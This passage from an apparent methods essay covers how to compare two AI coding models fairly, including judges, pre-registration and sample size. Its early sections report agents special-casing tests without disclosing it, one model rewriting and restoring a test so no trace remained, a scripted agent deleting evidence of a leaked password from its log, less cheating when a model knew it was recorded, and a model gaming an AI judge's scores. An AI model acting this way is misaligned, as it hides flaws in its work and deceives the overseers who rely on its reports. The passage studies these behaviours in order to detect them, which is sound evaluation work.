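| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

The final reports were enough because the agents named the special case in all 55 when asked to describe their work. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger model Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

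The signed record also revealed that in three runs Sonnet rewrote the faulty test, ran it and then restored it, which left no trace in the final files. In a demonstration, a scripted agent sent out a planted password and deleted the evidence from its own log. A simple keyword check of that log found nothing, but the signed record still contained the commands. Sonnet never altered its log in 40 runs, so the demonstration shows only that such tampering is possible. Ghosh concludes that the record can't replace a judge, but that a judge should read it.

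Ghosh also found that adding "This session is recorded." to the instructions cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6, and that telling the model not to special-case tests cut it to 1. If the instructions reveal that the model is being evaluated, the evaluation may therefore find less cheating than occurs in daily use. A and B should get the same instructions, and these should match the ones programmers normally use.

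### When the judge becomes the target

In both of these studies, nobody had trained the agents to satisfy the judge. Wahi describes a case in which an automatic process revised a model's instructions to improve its scores from an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

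Tuning an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of tuning a judge of code quality, using expert scores for 54 repositories. Tighter definitions and extra checks helped little. In the last round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score. This brought a gain of 9.3 points, but the judge still matched the experts exactly in only 28 cases.

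Another design has the judge solve the task first, then compare its answer with the model's. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that this made results worse on a task the judge couldn't solve. The paper recommends testing a judge's own answers against hidden checks before trusting its verdicts.

A judge can also look more useful than it is because some tasks are easier than others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge of chatbot answers whose scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. When it picked the best of four answers to the same question, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of the agreement came from questions on which all the answers were good or all were bad. In a separate test with pairs of answers, having the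 judge compare the two directly instead of scoring each alone raised the figure from 21% to 61%, although some of these pairs were easy. If A and B attempt the same task, the judge should see both solutions together.

Despite the risk of gaming, an AI judge is probably the best inexpensive detector of crude cheating, as long as neither model has learned from it. The company should choose a judge that played no part in training either model, keep its instructions private, and have people check a random sample of the changes it cleared as well as those it flagged. If the judge begins to miss more of the cheating that people find, the company should replace it.

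### Several measures, some of them late

Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of defective changes. If their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of defective changes escape all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three miss the same defects, 30% escape, and the second and third checks add nothing. Churn, recorded fixes and traced bugs overlap in this way because each depends on somebody noticing a problem, whereas an audit or a scanner can find defects that nobody has noticed.

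Using more measures gives developers more chances to find one that favours their model. With five unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, two equally good models will show a statistically significant difference on at least one measure 23% of the time. Combining the measures into a single score avoids this, but gives developers a new target and hides disagreements between the measures. It is better to name one main measure in advance and report the others beside it.

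Late outcomes are harder to train on, because a reward that arrives after a year is little use for a model that changes every few months. They also catch defects that take time to surface. However, by the time the results arrive, nobody may be using the models any more. The company can publish an early result based on audits, then check after a year whether the model with fewer audited defects also caused fewer problems. If it did, early audits deserve more trust in the next comparison, at least between models with similar training.

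### Fixing the analysis in advance

Analysts can draw the wrong conclusion from good data if they choose their method after seeing the results. In Rahman and colleagues' study, different reasonable analysis choices led to opposite conclusions about Devin's code. An analysis plan written beforehand removes the freedom to choose a method that way. It should name the main outcome, define a defect, list the allowed exclusions and state when the study ends. It can also include a specification curve, with one main analysis and a fixed list of alternatives to run alongside it.

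In Ghosh's work, which followed such a plan, the software would not start a paid run if the rules, code or instructions differed from the registered versions. Ghosh planned to follow one small trial with a larger study if the agents made at least three false claims of success. The scoring program counted two, so the decision was to stop. Ghosh then found two faults in the program, and the corrected count was five. The paper reports the original decision as the result and the correction as a later analysis.

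A plan can't correct a badly chosen measure, and a specification curve is only as useful as the alternatives it includes. If forty alternatives all track lines by their line number, their results will agree but share the same error.

### A protocol for A and B

Together, these safeguards suggest the following study.

1. **Equal search.** A and B start from the same base model. Their developers get the same computing budget, try the same number of versions and spend the same effort on instructions. They choose their final versions using tests that play no further part.
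2. **Custody.** The developers hand over the finished models to a separate team, which runs them on its own servers. The developers see no results until the end.
3. **Registration.** The team deposits its analysis plan with an outsider before the first task.
4. **Assignment.** The team pairs similar repositories and assigns one of each pair to A and the other to B at random. Whole repositories are the unit, to limit interference between the models. Programmers don't learn which model they have.
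5. **Counting.** Every task counts for the model assigned to it, whether anyone merges the code, rejects it or gives up.
6. **Main outcome.** Auditors examine each change as the model proposed it, before reviewers have altered it, and decide whether it contains a defect. They don't know which model wrote it. Some of the changes they receive have known defects, to measure how many they miss.
7. **Secondary outcomes.** The team records churn after 90 days and after a year, separating corrections from other rewriting. It also records reviewers' time, and gives a sample of the code to other authors for follow-on tasks.

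The main measure is the share of assigned tasks for which the model proposed a defective change. A model could lower this share by proposing nothing, so the team also reports the share of tasks that ended without a usable change. Before the evaluation starts, the team should write into its plan how large a difference between models in this second share would prevent it from naming a winner.

Churn is secondary because B's training reward resembles it. If B has less churn but no fewer audited defects, the company learns that B's code needs less rewriting, though not why, and has no evidence of better quality. The audit isn't perfectly neutral, since auditors may like the same polished code that users keep. But auditors run the code and look for faults, which a user in a hurry may not do.

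### How large the study must be

Suppose the true defect rates are 5% for one model and 4% for the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of changes from each model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0384, and *n* is about 6,700.

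This formula treats every change as independent, but changes in one repository resemble each other. The intra-repository correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance on a scale where 0 means none. If each repository supplies *m* changes, the company has to multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With 50 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each model then needs about 23,200 changes from about 465 repositories. The table shows how the required sample size depends on the assumptions.

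| Defect rates | Changes per repository | Correlation | Changes per model | Repositories per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 50 | 0 | 6,700 | 135 |
| 5% and 4% | 50 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 201 |
| 5% and 4% | 50 | 0.05 | 23,200 | 465 |
| 5% and 4% | 50 | 0.10 | 39,800 | 796 |
| 5% and 4% | 10 | 0.05 | 9,800 | 978 |
| 5% and 3% | 50 | 0.05 | 5,200 | 104 |

The correlation ρ = 0.05 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Rahman and colleagues note that in Xia and Miller's data, nearly all the variation in results between projects reflected real differences rather than chance. That share of variation is a different quantity from ρ, but its size is a reason to estimate ρ from a pilot study first. Pairing similar repositories and adjusting for their earlier defect rates should reduce the numbers somewhat.

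Each additional change from the same repository adds less information. If changes within a repository have a correlation of 0.05, the repository provides no more information than 20 independent changes, however many it supplies, so each model needs at least 337 repositories.

Auditing is the largest cost. Auditing all 46,400 changes from the two models, at half an hour each, would take about 23,200 hours, or 13 years of one person's work. Auditing ten random changes per repository would cut that to under six years, but the study would then need almost 2,000 repositories. The company could also have an AI judge screen every change, and have people audit all the flagged changes and a random sample of the rest. This saves the most work when the judge is good, because the changes it clears then contain few defects.

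Only the maker of a popular tool, or a group of companies, could run the full study. A company with 40 repositories, 20 for each model, could reliably detect only a difference as large as 5% versus 11%. It would learn more from a laboratory comparison in which both models do the same tasks and auditors examine both solutions.
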